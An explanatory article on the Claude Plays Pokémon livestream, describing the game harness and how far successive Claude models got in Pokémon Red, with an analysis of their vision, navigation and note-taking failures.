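# Claude Plays Pokémon after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

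## The stream and the tools each model was given

Claude Plays Pokémon is a Twitch livestream in which Claude, Anthropic's family of AI language models, plays the Game Boy game Pokémon Red with nobody else at the controls. David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build software on Claude, created and runs the stream. It began in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Hershey has since restarted the game with later models. The model can interact with the game only through a harness, which is software that shows it the screen, carries out its button presses and stores its notes. Hershey has changed the harness several times, so comparing two models requires knowing what help each one had.

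### Why Hershey built it

Hershey began the project in June 2024, he recalled in MLOps Community's interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025). Customers were building agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by repeatedly choosing an action and looking at the result. He wanted a project where he could experiment with building agents himself, and he picked the one he expected to enjoy most. A colleague had already connected Claude to the game as a small test. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (April 2025) traces part of the idea to Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream on which 1.16 million people steered the same game by typing commands into the chat.

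The project also filled a gap in how Anthropic measured its models. Most tests of a language model grade its answers to questions, but Hershey wanted to see how Claude handled a long project on its own, according to The Information. Long projects are hard to grade. Pokémon makes this easier because it has clear milestones, such as whether the model has beaten a gym leader after ten hours of play.

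The first models made little progress. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reported that Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the story begins. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left the house and wandered around, and an updated version in October 2024 got its first Pokémon. Hershey considered opening the stream to the public at that point, but thought it would be over in twelve hours.

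### The game

Pokémon Red dates from 1996. The player walks a character around a map of towns, roads and caves, seen from above, and catches creatures that fight other people's creatures in turn-based battles. Eight towns have a gym, and beating the gym's leader earns a badge. A player with all eight badges may enter Victory Road, the last dungeon. After that, the player has to beat the trainers of the Elite Four one after another, and then the player's rival in the final battle.

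The player also has to get past obstacles that block much of the map. A Pokémon can clear these only after learning a particular move from an item called an HM, and finding each HM is a separate task. Cut removes small trees, Surf crosses water and Strength pushes boulders.

The player meets the main obstacles in roughly this order. Viridian Forest, a maze of trees, comes before the first gym, and the cave of Mt. Moon comes before the second, in Cerulean City. The player must then get a ticket for a ship, the S.S. Anne, from a man named Bill. The ship's captain gives out Cut, which the player needs to remove a tree blocking the third gym. The player then goes through Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, before reaching the Team Rocket Hideout and the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, which is behind another tree that must be cut. The hideout's floors have spinner tiles, which are arrows that send the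 character sliding in a fixed direction.

*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, lists the later obstacles in the order one run met them: Silph Co., an office tower with many floors; the Safari Zone; the Pokémon Mansion; and, after all eight badges, the boulder puzzles of Victory Road. Some of these depend on earlier ones. The player needs Strength to move the boulders in Victory Road, and gets the Strength HM by trading a set of gold teeth found in the Safari Zone. A player who misses the teeth may not realize it until many hours later. The order isn't entirely fixed, since the player can clear the Team Rocket Hideout before or after Erika's gym.

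### One step of the harness

The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy. Each step begins with a screenshot. The harness also reads a few facts from the emulator's memory and passes them to the model as text, so the model receives the name of its location even when it misreads the picture. Hershey added the memory reading because Claude saw pixel art so poorly. He told MLOps Community that the text was minor, consisting of the current location and a few other things. His public starter code, a simplified version for people who want to try the idea themselves, supplies more. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*, an independent blogger's test of a later model, lists money, badges, coordinates, the state of the player's Pokémon and any dialogue on the screen. An overlay on the game picture also helped Claude make sense of the world,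 and Anthropic's coding agent wrote much of the overlay's code.

The model then reasons in writing, often for a paragraph, and ends by calling a tool. In a typical case from the 3.7 Sonnet run, reported by Engadget, the model writes that it has met a wild Zubat on the way to a certain coordinate, refers to its plan to flee from such battles, and presses one button. The harness passes the press to the emulator, takes a new screenshot, and starts the next step. The model receives no input between screenshots, so if the character has walked into a tree, only the next screenshot can show it.

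The model started with three tools. One pressed the Game Boy's buttons, and another edited the model's notes. The third, the navigator, walked the character to a tile the model chose on the current screen, if a path existed. Hershey built it because Claude was bad at judging the distance to where it wanted to go. The prompt told the model to use the navigator for walking around and to press the buttons directly in battle.

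Hershey called the navigator the only real simplification in the harness. This slightly understates the rest of the harness, since exact coordinates help considerably when a model cannot see the screen well. The navigator worked only within the current screen, so a model looking for an exit four screens away still had to work out the direction itself.

### Summaries and notes

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of recent text and images, called its context window. Three days into the first public stream, Claude had taken 16,884 actions and received about as many screenshots, far more than would fit. To handle this, the harness had Claude write a summary of what had happened after every 30 actions. The summary replaced the full history, and the next 30 actions began from there.

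A summary that carried everything forward would soon grow too long, so the model kept lasting facts in its notes. The notes were in its prompt at every step and remained after each clearing. Only the model edited them. It might record that electric attacks work well against water Pokémon, or where it had found a door. Hershey said he did not know whether this was the best arrangement.

The quality of the notes mattered a great deal because the model could lose its earlier history. In its third public run, 3.7 Sonnet escaped Mt. Moon by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which makes the game return the player to a healing centre. The centre was on the side where it had entered the cave, but the model thought it had crossed and deleted all its notes about the cave. With the history gone too, it had to explore Mt. Moon again from scratch.

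To guard against such errors, early versions of the harness used a second Claude instance, the critic, to review the player's notes and actions for contradictions, stale entries and signs of going in circles. In the second public run, the critic detected that the player had been stuck in a loop around Mt. Moon for about three days.

### What Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed

In Anthropic's own run, 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. It won the third after about 35,000 actions, according to the chart Anthropic published with the model. That is roughly six days of nonstop play at the pace of the stream's first three days. Hershey told Engadget that 3.7 Sonnet was the first model with which "you could squint and see signs of life."

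The public runs went less well. The second ended with two badges because the model never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. The same model could finish a run with two badges or three, and the chart shows the better result.

### What Hershey changed, and what he took away

Hershey's ideal was a model that starts a game with "no preparation, no guidance", and he wanted to stay as close to that as he could rather than build the harness most likely to win. He told Engadget that he could have programmed a route through the game, but that this would only have tested whether Claude can follow instructions, which everyone already knew it could. The model was not trained to play the game, although it had learned the gym leaders' names and order from ordinary text.

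Hershey said in March 2025 that his most common change with each new model was to cut instructions from the prompt. He had filled it with warnings against particular stupid mistakes, which he called "band aids", and a newer model played better without them. Cutting them therefore helped the model as well as the test, so a shorter prompt is not necessarily a handicap.

The additions are easier to list. The table shows the main changes for the models whose harness differed noticeably from the one before.

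| Model | Notes | Movement and buttons | Vision and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | As many as the model cares to create; the critic reviews them | Buttons, and a navigator for visible tiles | Screenshot, state text, tips in the prompt |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | One ready-made file | Several tool calls in one step | No better eyesight, by Hershey's account |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No major change known | Navigator handles Surf and side entrances to gates, and avoids spinner and teleport tiles | Screenshot waits until spinning stops; fewer tailored prompts |
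| Opus 4.7, spring 2026 | Earlier limits on files gone | Longer button sequences, including repeated presses in dialogue and menus | Zoom tool and stored screenshots |

Hershey relaunched the stream with Opus 4 in front of an audience of developers, starting the program remotely on a machine in his basement in Seattle. He considered the restriction to a single memory file a big improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been able to create any number of files, and doing so had mostly hurt its performance.

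The other differences came from the model. In the talk *Claude plays Pokemon* (2025), Hershey explained that 3.7 Sonnet tended to call one tool and wait, so writing a note took an extra round. Opus 4 could press a button and update its notes in the same step. It could also reason at length between tool calls. Hershey's example was the screen for entering the player's name, where the cursor jumps to the opposite side of the grid when it moves past the edge. Earlier models had concluded the game was broken. Opus 4 went back over the cursor's positions letter by letter and worked out that it had wrapped around.

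Sequences of button presses also caused problems. Opus 4 would queue a long run of presses to get through a conversation, assuming it could stop when the conversation ended. But it got no screenshot until the whole sequence was done, so the extra presses often restarted the conversation. Hershey had seen Claude accidentally overwrite one of its Pokémon's moves this way too. He added a warning to the prompt, and later versions of the harness limited what the model could press in one step.

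Hershey published a list of changes for Opus 4.5, part of which Joshua Levine copied into a comment on the forum LessWrong. One change added support for Surf, which no earlier model had got far enough to need. A more important change concerned spinner tiles. The navigator could previously plan a path across a spinner, which would make the character slide off somewhere else, and the harness could take its screenshot before the slide ended. Hershey described such accidents as impossible for the model to notice. In the new version, the navigator avoided spinner and teleport tiles, and when the model deliberately stepped onto a spinner, it saw where it had ended up. This fixed a fault in the harness, but it also made the Team Rocket Hideout easier, one of the places where earlier models had got stuck.

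No comparable list of additions is known for Opus 4.6. The notes had become more organized by then, at least in the Pokémon runs that Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes, where Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders after 14,000 steps.

Opus 4.7, which finished the game, received two new tools. One enlarged a chosen part of the screen, which often helps language models make out small details even though it adds no information. The other let the model save all or part of a screenshot to look at later, as a visual record alongside its written notes. Hershey also relaxed the limit on button presses, so a single step could cover more play than in earlier runs. For instance, the model could run from a wild Pokémon in fewer steps.

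The critic was also gone by then, along with hints for interpreting the picture, much of the general advice in the prompt and the limits on memory files. Hershey cut a batch of tailored prompts for Opus 4.5. It is unclear in which run he removed the critic, but *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5* places its removal, and that of the visual hints, before the Opus 4.7 version. Anthropic later gave another model much less help in another game. It announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no navigator, no map and no text from the game's memory.

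## How far each model got

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best result was three badges, and for the next nine months no Claude model won a fourth. Opus 4.5 then won all eight in a single run over the winter of 2025–26. Opus 4.6 reached the same point in far fewer steps, and Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The table covers only Pokémon Red. Some runs are measured in steps and others in hours, and the amount of play in a step varied between runs.

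| Model | When it played | Badges | Furthest point | Steps and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | From February 2025 | 3 at best | Short of Rock Tunnel | About 35,000 steps to the third badge in Anthropic's own run |
| Opus 4 | May to August 2025 | 3 | Celadon City, outside Erika's gym | 54,000 steps and 380 hours partway through |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | No more than 3 | No further than Opus 4 | Faster than before to the same point |
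| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 to February 2026 | 8 | Victory Road | About 230,000 steps |
| Opus 4.6 | From February 2026 | 8 | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there, then months stuck |
| Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 8 | Finished the game | About 325 hours |

### Opus 4 and the launch claims

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and used Pokémon to illustrate what was new about it. The company said the model had played continuously for 24 hours, compared with 45 minutes for its predecessor. It also said that at one point in the game, Opus 4 worked out that it needed a certain ability to progress and spent two days training before moving on. Anthropic also mentioned a "Navigation Guide" that the model wrote for itself while playing.

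It didn't mention badges. When a reporter asked, Hershey said that Opus 4 had won three, the same number as 3.7 Sonnet.

Both things can be true, because hours of continuous play do not measure progress in the game. A model can play for 24 hours and spend them all walking around the same building. The 45-minute figure is also hard to take literally, since 3.7 Sonnet had played for days on the public stream. Anthropic presumably meant how long a model keeps working sensibly towards one goal. This is useful to know, and two days of training for a later obstacle is a reasonable example, but a model can pursue a goal steadily for two days and still fail to find its way out of a building.

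The public run of Opus 4 was faster than 3.7 Sonnet's and got somewhat further across the map. Viewers followed it closely on Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), where they bet play money on what the model would do next. By about step 38,000, Opus 4 was in Rock Tunnel, which no earlier run had reached, and it had its third badge by step 50,000. The 3.7 Sonnet run that the page lists for comparison got its third badge at around step 61,000.

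An error by the harness's critic sent Opus 4 on a detour. Opus 4 needed a Pokémon that could learn Cut to get into the third gym, and none on its team could. It ran into a wild Oddish, which can learn the move, but the critic wrongly ruled it out and recommended a Farfetch'd instead. Players can get a Farfetch'd only by trading, so Opus 4 got a Spearow and traded it for one.

Opus 4 spent more than 50 hours in Rock Tunnel, longer than its first trip through Mt. Moon. The stream then went down for several days while the game continued. When the stream came back, Opus 4 had left the tunnel and reached Celadon City, where Erika's gym and the Team Rocket Hideout are. According to the logs, it was in Lavender Town, the stop before Celadon, at step 52,279.

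After about 380 hours and 54,000 steps, Opus 4 still had no fourth badge. OpenAI's o3 finished the same game in 388 hours, with a much more elaborate harness. The step count makes Opus 4's failure to get the badge look worse than it was, because Opus 4 had been in Lavender Town fewer than 2,000 steps earlier and so had barely started looking for the fourth gym leader.

The following two months are better evidence. Opus 4 was in Celadon by about 9 June, and Hershey did not reset the game until about 7 August. After it arrived, Manifold traders could bet on whether it would win a fourth badge, enter Erika's gym or find the Lift Key, which works the elevator in the hideout. Opus 4 did none of these before the reset.

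### The models that got stuck in the same place

Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, got no further in the story. Neither did Opus 4.1, from August 2025, or Sonnet 4.5, from late September. All of them stopped at Erika's gym and the Team Rocket Hideout.

These models reached the same point faster, so "no progress" fairly describes how far they got but is too harsh on how they played. Badge counts don't measure speed, which also makes the next jump look more sudden than it probably was.

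### Opus 4.5: eight badges and 230,000 steps

Opus 4.5 began its run in late November 2025. It had little trouble with Viridian Forest, Mt. Moon and the search for the captain of the S.S. Anne, all of which had taken earlier models a long time. Then it reached Celadon and got stuck as well.

It spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around the top of Erika's gym looking for an open path, when it needed to cut down a tree. Eventually it gave up and went to the Team Rocket Hideout. There it found the Lift Key, the first thing it had done that no earlier Claude had managed. The hideout and some other tasks took more than 13,000 steps, including 9,000 at a single spot where it failed to take the spinner tiles to its left. When it returned to the gym, it found the tree almost at once, but it took a few more hours to notice the trees inside that blocked the way to Erika.

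Opus 4.5 had taken about 29,000 steps when it reached Silph Co. Subtracting the 8,000 at the gym and the 13,000 that followed leaves about 8,000 for everything else, including the whole journey to Celadon. Opus 4 had needed more than 52,000 steps for that journey, so the difference is large even if these rounded figures are fairly inaccurate.

The model had more trouble in Silph Co., where it had to find the Card Key, an item on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. It searched for just over 50,000 steps, more than it had spent on the whole game up to then. Many viewers had given up hope by the time it picked up the key, on a trip that looked no different from the others.

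Opus 4.5 finished the Safari Zone, which viewers had expected to be the hardest part of the game, in about 8,000 steps. It got Surf there but not the gold teeth. The Pokémon Mansion on Cinnabar Island, where the player presses switches to open and close barriers, then took 112,000 steps. That was about five weeks at the run's average of just over 3,000 steps a day.

The model then moved quickly. It worked out that it needed Strength, used its notes to go back for the gold teeth, and entered Victory Road with all eight badges. At about 230,000 steps it was stuck on the boulder puzzles, pushing boulders towards floor switches that it had trouble recognizing. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two weeks after Opus 4.5 entered the cave, and Hershey reset the game.

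| Part of the Opus 4.5 run | Steps | Share of 230,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before Silph Co. | 29,000 | 13% |
| Silph Co. | 50,000 | 22% |
| Safari Zone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Pokémon Mansion | 112,000 | 49% |
| Everything else, including Victory Road up to that point | 31,000 | 13% |

The model therefore spent 70% of the run in two buildings. Adding the 8,000 steps outside Erika's gym and the 9,000 at the spinner tiles brings the share to 78%. In each of these four places, the model was failing to find one thing. The rest of the game, from the first house to the boulder puzzles, took about 51,000 steps.

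The step total is therefore a poor guide to how well Opus 4.5 played in general. It played competently for long stretches and then very badly for weeks. If it had happened to notice the Card Key on its first day in Silph Co., the total would have been tens of thousands of steps lower, even though the model would have been no better.

Patience also mattered. Viewers regularly declared the run doomed and called for Hershey to step in, but until Victory Road the model eventually stumbled on the answer each time. A person who had this much trouble finding things would have quit much earlier. But patience can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4 had about eleven weeks and Opus 4.5 about ten. Opus 4 spent two months stuck in Celadon, while Opus 4.5 got past both obstacles there in roughly 21,000 steps, with some help from the navigator changes at the hideout.

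### Opus 4.6: a fast run to the same cave

Opus 4.6 started over in February 2026 and reached Victory Road, near the end of the game, in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 had taken about that many steps to reach Silph Co. and roughly seven times as many to reach Victory Road.

It must have avoided the worst of the earlier traps, since its 30,000 steps are fewer than the 50,000 previously spent in Silph Co. or the 112,000 in the mansion. Most of the saving must have come from those two buildings. But 30,000 is also well below the roughly 51,000 steps Opus 4.5 spent outside its four worst spots, though those 51,000 include some time on the boulder puzzles.

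Opus 4.6 then got stuck in Victory Road for months. It solved the first boulder puzzle largely by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach until something happened. This worked less well on the later puzzles, where there were more places to try, and the model became less certain that there was a switch at all. Opus 4.6 therefore got no further than Opus 4.5, even though it had played most of the game far more efficiently.

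### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Opus 4.7 was not faster than Opus 4.6 at everything. It left dungeons more readily when it ran into difficulty, and it often had several unfinished at once. In Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, a move that lights up dark caves, but the trip gained it nothing because the harness already marked the tiles Claude could walk on. In Silph Co., it had the Card Key but couldn't work out how to use it on a door, so it left to do something else and solved the problem when it came back. All of these breaks added travel, though some of them helped.

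In Victory Road, the model could see the switches, but the puzzles were still slow. On one, it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left, although its own notes and saved screenshots showed the switch on that side. It also solved some puzzles several times unnecessarily. Still, it was the first Claude model to get out of the cave in Pokémon Red.

After that came the Elite Four and the rival, whom the game calls Blue. A loss to any of the five means starting again with the first. Opus 4.7 needed more than one attempt, and on one of them it lost a close battle to Blue. Before trying again, it bought healing items and revives, which bring back a Pokémon that has fainted. It used a revive on its Ivysaur in the final battle and won.

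After losing to the last opponent, Opus 4.5 went shopping before its next attempt, as a person usually would. This was unusual for the model, which had rarely done anything that did not serve its immediate goal. It prepared for a battle that was still four opponents away, then remembered during the battle what it had bought. Viewers who had watched Claude spend months in Victory Road were surprised at how quickly it got through the Elite Four.

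Opus 4.7 won the game in May 2026, about fifteen months after the stream began. Since February, forecasters had expected a win in May or June, after being much too optimistic the year before. The run took about 325 hours, more than twelve times the 26 or so that an average person takes. By comparison, Opus 4 had three badges after 380 hours.

The number of steps is less certain. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives about 112,000 over "multiple months of play", which would be about 345 steps an hour over 325 hours. Opus 4 averaged about 140 an hour, and Opus 4.5 about 160 in its first two weeks. Opus 4.7 could fit more button presses into each step, so its steps should, if anything, have taken longer. The 112,000 figure is also identical to the count for Opus 4.5 in the Pokémon Mansion, so it may well be a mix-up. At the pace of the earlier runs, 325 hours would come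 to around 50,000 steps.

Fable 5 was the next Claude model to finish a Pokémon game. It completed FireRed off stream, and Anthropic showed the June 2026 run in a time-lapse video lasting less than a minute.

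## Vision, navigation and memory

Opus 4.5 spent most of its run in a few places, each time failing to find one thing. Poor vision accounts for many of the earliest models' failures, but it doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's, because that model often walked past what it needed even when it was on the screen. It also lost time because it wrote incorrect notes, explored poorly and was slow to drop ideas that weren't working.

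### Vision and attention

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was bad at working out what a screenshot showed, such as which shapes were doors, walls, people or items. Hershey told Ars Technica, in an interview excerpted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can’t beat Pokémon*, that Claude was "still not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all" and constantly tried to walk into walls. Near the start of the game, the player chooses a first Pokémon from three balls on a table. Language models of early 2025 had difficulty locating the balls, and some took the wrong one by accident.

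Opus 4.5 had no trouble with doors, and it recognized gyms, shops and healing centres as soon as they came into view. It could also tell the important characters apart, including Erika. Training on more pictures of Pokémon characters may explain part of this improvement, but it can't explain all of it. Earlier models had read plenty about Erika but couldn't use that knowledge while they couldn't make out the figures on the screen.

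People also have to learn how the game draws things. One commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post about 3.7 Sonnet's troubles, recalled being unable to leave the first room as a child. The exit is a carpet, and the player has to stand on it and press down. The elevator in the Team Rocket Hideout is just as hard to recognize, since it looks more like a rug than an elevator.

Opus 4.5's worst mistakes came from failing to attend to things that didn't fit what it expected to find. At the spot in the hideout where it lost about 9,000 steps, the only way forward was over two left-pointing spinner tiles immediately to its left, though the model knew its goal was to the right. It came back to this spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. It also kept trying to step onto some green boxes, apparently mistaking them for spinners,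 although it could usually tell the two apart when it was further from its goal. The tiles looked the same in both cases, so poor vision can't be the only problem.

The harness may have made this worse. According to the change list that Levine copied, Hershey had marked spinner tiles as not navigable, so the harness treated the only way forward as a wall.

The tree outside Erika's gym was a similar case. Opus 4.5 walked past the tree, which was in plain view, while looking for an open path. It spotted the tree minutes later on its way back, after it had stopped looking for one. It had correctly linked Cut to getting into the gym, but it spent part of its 8,000 steps there trying to cut through the roof.

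The model also saw things that weren't there. After hours of looking for the elevator, it mistook a grey wall for the elevator, even though it had seen the real one earlier. Mistakes like this were most common when it was close to what it was looking for.

Viewers compared this to inattentional blindness, the effect in which people watching a basketball game fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. One suggestion was that the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the input affects the output, gives very little weight to whatever seems irrelevant to the current goal. This fits what happened, but watching the stream can't confirm it.

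Much of Opus 4.5's trouble in Silph Co. came from a mistaken belief that items on the ground were worthless, which it held more strongly than any other Claude model did. The Card Key is one of those items. The model often failed to see the key, even though the harness added a small text label to items and characters. When it did see the key, it tended to dismiss it as an unimportant person. Better vision would have helped, but the model also walked past other items without picking them up.

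Opus 4.7 saw better but still misread things. It could see the trees that Cut removes, though it didn't always realize it could cut them, and it could read the direction of the hideout's arrows after zooming in. In Silph Co. it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the Card Key. It solved this on a later visit by trying the button on the "conveyor belt" anyway.

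### The switch in Victory Road

The boulder puzzles in Victory Road are the hardest case to explain. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both got stuck there, and the usual explanation was that they couldn't see the floor switches, which appear as tiles with a circle on them. Opus 4.6's behavior fits this explanation, since it tried every tile and doubted that there was a switch, which it should have had no reason to do if it could see one.

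A viewer of the Opus 4.6 run disagreed, saying that the model did see that the tile looked different and wrote down several guesses about what it was. Often it assumed the tile was an item, and it mostly ignored items. At other times it dismissed the tile as floor decoration. Occasionally it wrote that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. Sometimes it also considered looking for the right tile before pushing anything, but then it would notice a ladder and go back to bumping into walls in search of invisible doors.

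If this is right, the model failed mainly at reasoning. It needed to put a boulder on a special tile, so it should have started with the only tile that looked special. It didn't draw this conclusion even after checking that the tile wasn't an item.

The viewer's account is more convincing for Opus 4.6, because a model that describes a tile as unusual has clearly seen it. It is weaker for Opus 4.5, which the viewer only vaguely remembered doing the same. It also has to explain why Opus 4.7 had so much less trouble. Anthropic had improved that model's vision, and it recognized the switches without the zoom tool. Both explanations are probably partly true. A model can more easily convince itself that a tile is decoration when the tile looks blurry and slightly odd than when it clearly looks like a switch. One test would be to show Opus 4.6 the same screenshots outside the game and ask it which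 tile a boulder should go on. If it reliably picked the switch, its vision was good enough.

The puzzles were still hard even when the model could see the switch. One took Opus 4.7 nearly a day, and the difficulty was mostly spatial. The model could identify where the boulder had to go but couldn't work out how to get it there.

### Navigation

Navigation requires knowing where the character is, which ways are open, and which places are still unexplored. The harness's navigator could only walk the character across a single screen, so the model had to handle the rest of the navigation.

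Claude 3.7 Sonnet was very poor at navigation. In its second public run, it took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* It searched solid walls for exits and kept choosing a nearby dead end over the longer route that led out. It also tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten.

The trouble came partly from a false deduction, which better vision would not have corrected. The model knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but the game uses that name for the road on both sides of Mt. Moon, and the model concluded that it could reach the city from the side it was already on. Whenever it wandered into the cave and started making progress, it deliberately let its Pokémon faint to get back outside and look for a road that didn't exist.

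The model also returned too often to places it already knew instead of exploring new ones. In one case it reached a ladder it had rarely found before, then turned around to check whether a ladder it had seen hundreds of times led anywhere. Its notes probably contributed to this, because familiar places appeared in them most often.

Opus 4.5 was better, though still worse than most children. It needed only a few loops around Vermilion City to find the dock. In the Safari Zone it searched one area after another in a fairly disciplined way. But it could spend days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever walking more than 20 tiles in that direction. It didn't understand that walking in front of a trainer starts a battle, and treated these battles as random. Opus 4.7 understood this and could steer around trainers it saw on screen.

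A map makes up for much of this weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 108 hours using a harness with a map that filled in as the model explored. The prompt included an instruction to explore nearly everything first. On the stream, Claude had no such map and had to reconstruct the layout from its notes.

The Pokémon Mansion was especially hard because its switches move the barriers, so a note that a corridor is blocked could become wrong the next time a switch was pressed. Opus 4.5 couldn't work out which presses had changed which barriers. It kept writing down wrong conclusions, and eventually seemed to find the key it needed more or less by luck.

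### Notes in place of memory

Claude doesn't learn from playing, because its training ends before the game starts. It relies on its context window for recent events and on its notes for everything older. Viewers compared this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person can't form new memories and may depend on written reminders. Like someone with that condition, Claude had no memory of its own to check a note against, so a single bad note could do a lot of harm. If anything, Claude's limitation is more severe, because people with this kind of amnesia can usually still get better at a physical skill with practice, whereas Claude has to reason its way through a familiar corridor every time.

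Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a lot of notes but made little use of them. It might record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a wall, then try the same wall the next time it saw it. It often seemed unaware of anything older than the last few messages, even when much of the earlier material was still in the context window. Viewers used to guess which part of its notes, if any, it would pay attention to.

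Some of the notes were also false. Hershey ended the first public run after the model had filled its notes with mistakes about its progress, which left it searching the southern wall of Cerulean City indefinitely. After the second run, he gave the model separate files for short-term and long-term notes, and its navigation improved. It still deleted its Mt. Moon notes in the third run, because it was using the system as intended but acting on a wrong belief.

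Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* claimed that Opus 4 "dramatically outperforms all previous models on memory capabilities" and gave the model's "Navigation Guide" to Pokémon as an example. *Claude 4 Advances Code Generation* quotes two pieces of advice from the guide, "If stuck, try OPPOSITE approach" and "Change Y-coordinate when horizontal movement fails." These rules are sensible and more useful than a record of everything that happened, but they don't show which parts of a building the model has already searched.

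Opus 4.5's notes were more practical. If it wrote down how to get somewhere, it could usually get there again. The best example is the gold teeth in the Safari Zone, which it had mentioned earlier but ignored on its first visit. Much later, it followed its stored route and reached them quickly. It also kept track of roughly the last fifteen minutes of play, so it repeated itself less.

Anthropic compared two models' notes in its post on harness design. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had mostly copied down what other characters told it, and two of the files contained nearly the same information about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges. It kept one file of lessons from its own failures, including that spinner mazes lead to different places depending on where the player enters. The file also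 recorded that a particular wall was solid along a stated range of coordinates, the kind of note that stops a model from searching the same wall again.

Anthropic doesn't say whether these runs were on the stream. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run can't have been part of the public series, which started with 3.7 Sonnet. The Opus 4.6 run might have been, since three badges at 14,000 steps fits the pace of that model's public run. The comparison makes the difference in note-taking look slightly larger than it is. A model stuck in the second town has met few difficulties to write about, so its notes would look thin even if it were good at choosing what to record.

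Tests outside Pokémon also suggest that later models make better use of memory. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web, Anthropic let models summarize their earlier work to make room for more. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, though the later models may also be better at searching. Anthropic later reported that keeping notes in files helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8 in Slay the Spire, a card game.

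A model that writes good notes can still delete them. According to the viewer who disputed the eyesight explanation, Opus 4.6 recorded what a Victory Road switch looks like, which helped it with the next puzzles, but it then deleted the note while tidying its files. It had no other memory of the switches, so it went back to guessing.

False notes can be worse than missing ones. qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an early test in which a small non-Claude model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. It relied on this note over what was on the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. qingze then added a rule to the prompt telling the model to treat its notes as past guesses and to test any claim that it was stuck. Opus 4.5 never had such an extreme failure, but one wrong assumption in its notes could still delay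 it for days.

Opus 4.7 could also catch such errors by checking its saved screenshots. In Cerulean City, it walked past the healing centre because the building had a blue roof, which it associated with shops. When it later found the real shop, it looked back at a saved screenshot and worked out that the first building had probably been the healing centre. The screenshots helped in small ways but probably didn't determine the outcome of the run.

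### Noticing that something isn't working

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely tried something different after repeated failures, which can get a player through the game even with poor vision and patchy notes. Hershey told Engadget that it "spends less time stuck on assumptions" than earlier models, but that it would still act on a wrong guess for hours. When it didn't realize that it had to talk to Bill, it kept walking in circles, entering the same buildings and saying that the game might be broken. Many viewers thought boredom would have helped. A child would have got fed up and started pressing buttons at random, which might well have worked.

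Opus 4 was more aware of its failures. Hershey said in the stream's chat that the model kept better track of what it was doing and so got "more distressed" when it couldn't figure something out. It would know that it had spent 100 steps on a problem, and he had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong. But knowing it was stuck didn't give it a better idea of what to try, as its two months in Celadon showed.

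Opus 4.5 was quicker to notice that it was repeating itself and to vary its approach, at least when the repetition was recent enough to be in its context window. Loops too long to fit in that window were harder to catch, and in Silph Co. and the mansion it kept trying small variations of the same mistaken ideas for weeks. Opus 4.6 mostly avoided this and, by viewers' count, took 9 days to get as far as Opus 4.5 had in 59, with 45 of the 50 days saved in those two buildings.

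Opus 4.7 seemed at least as good as Opus 4.5 at dropping a failing approach, though viewers disagreed about how it compared with Opus 4.6. One found it slightly more stubborn, while others stressed how readily it abandoned dungeons. Changing tactics within a puzzle usually helped, but leaving the puzzle altogether was riskier. Leaving helped with the locked door in Silph Co. but not in Rock Tunnel, where the model was having no more trouble than its predecessors and would have done better to keep going than to fetch Flash.

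This habit could have set Opus 4.7 back in Victory Road. The move Dig lets a player escape from a cave, which resets the boulder puzzles, and earlier Claude models had often used it when they got confused. Opus 4.7 never had Dig because none of its Pokémon could learn the move when it found the item that teaches it, and it later threw the item away to make room in its bag. Some viewers considered this an important piece of luck. Another thought Dig would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 had written down its solutions and could solve the puzzles again quickly.

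## Whether the runs show that the models improved

Many people who followed the stream treat it as evidence that Claude got smarter between early 2025 and mid-2026. They argue that the models must have improved, because later ones got further while Hershey kept the harness simple and roughly the same. *On getting unstuck*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says "a lot of it was just the AI getting smarter". Some viewers consider the stream the best available test of progress in language models, because the developers who ran Google's and OpenAI's models on Pokémon gave those models far more help.

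The models probably improved, but the argument from the runs has gaps. Hershey changed the harness, a step didn't always cover the same amount of play, and most models had only one public run. The models' training data also included a lot of text about the game.

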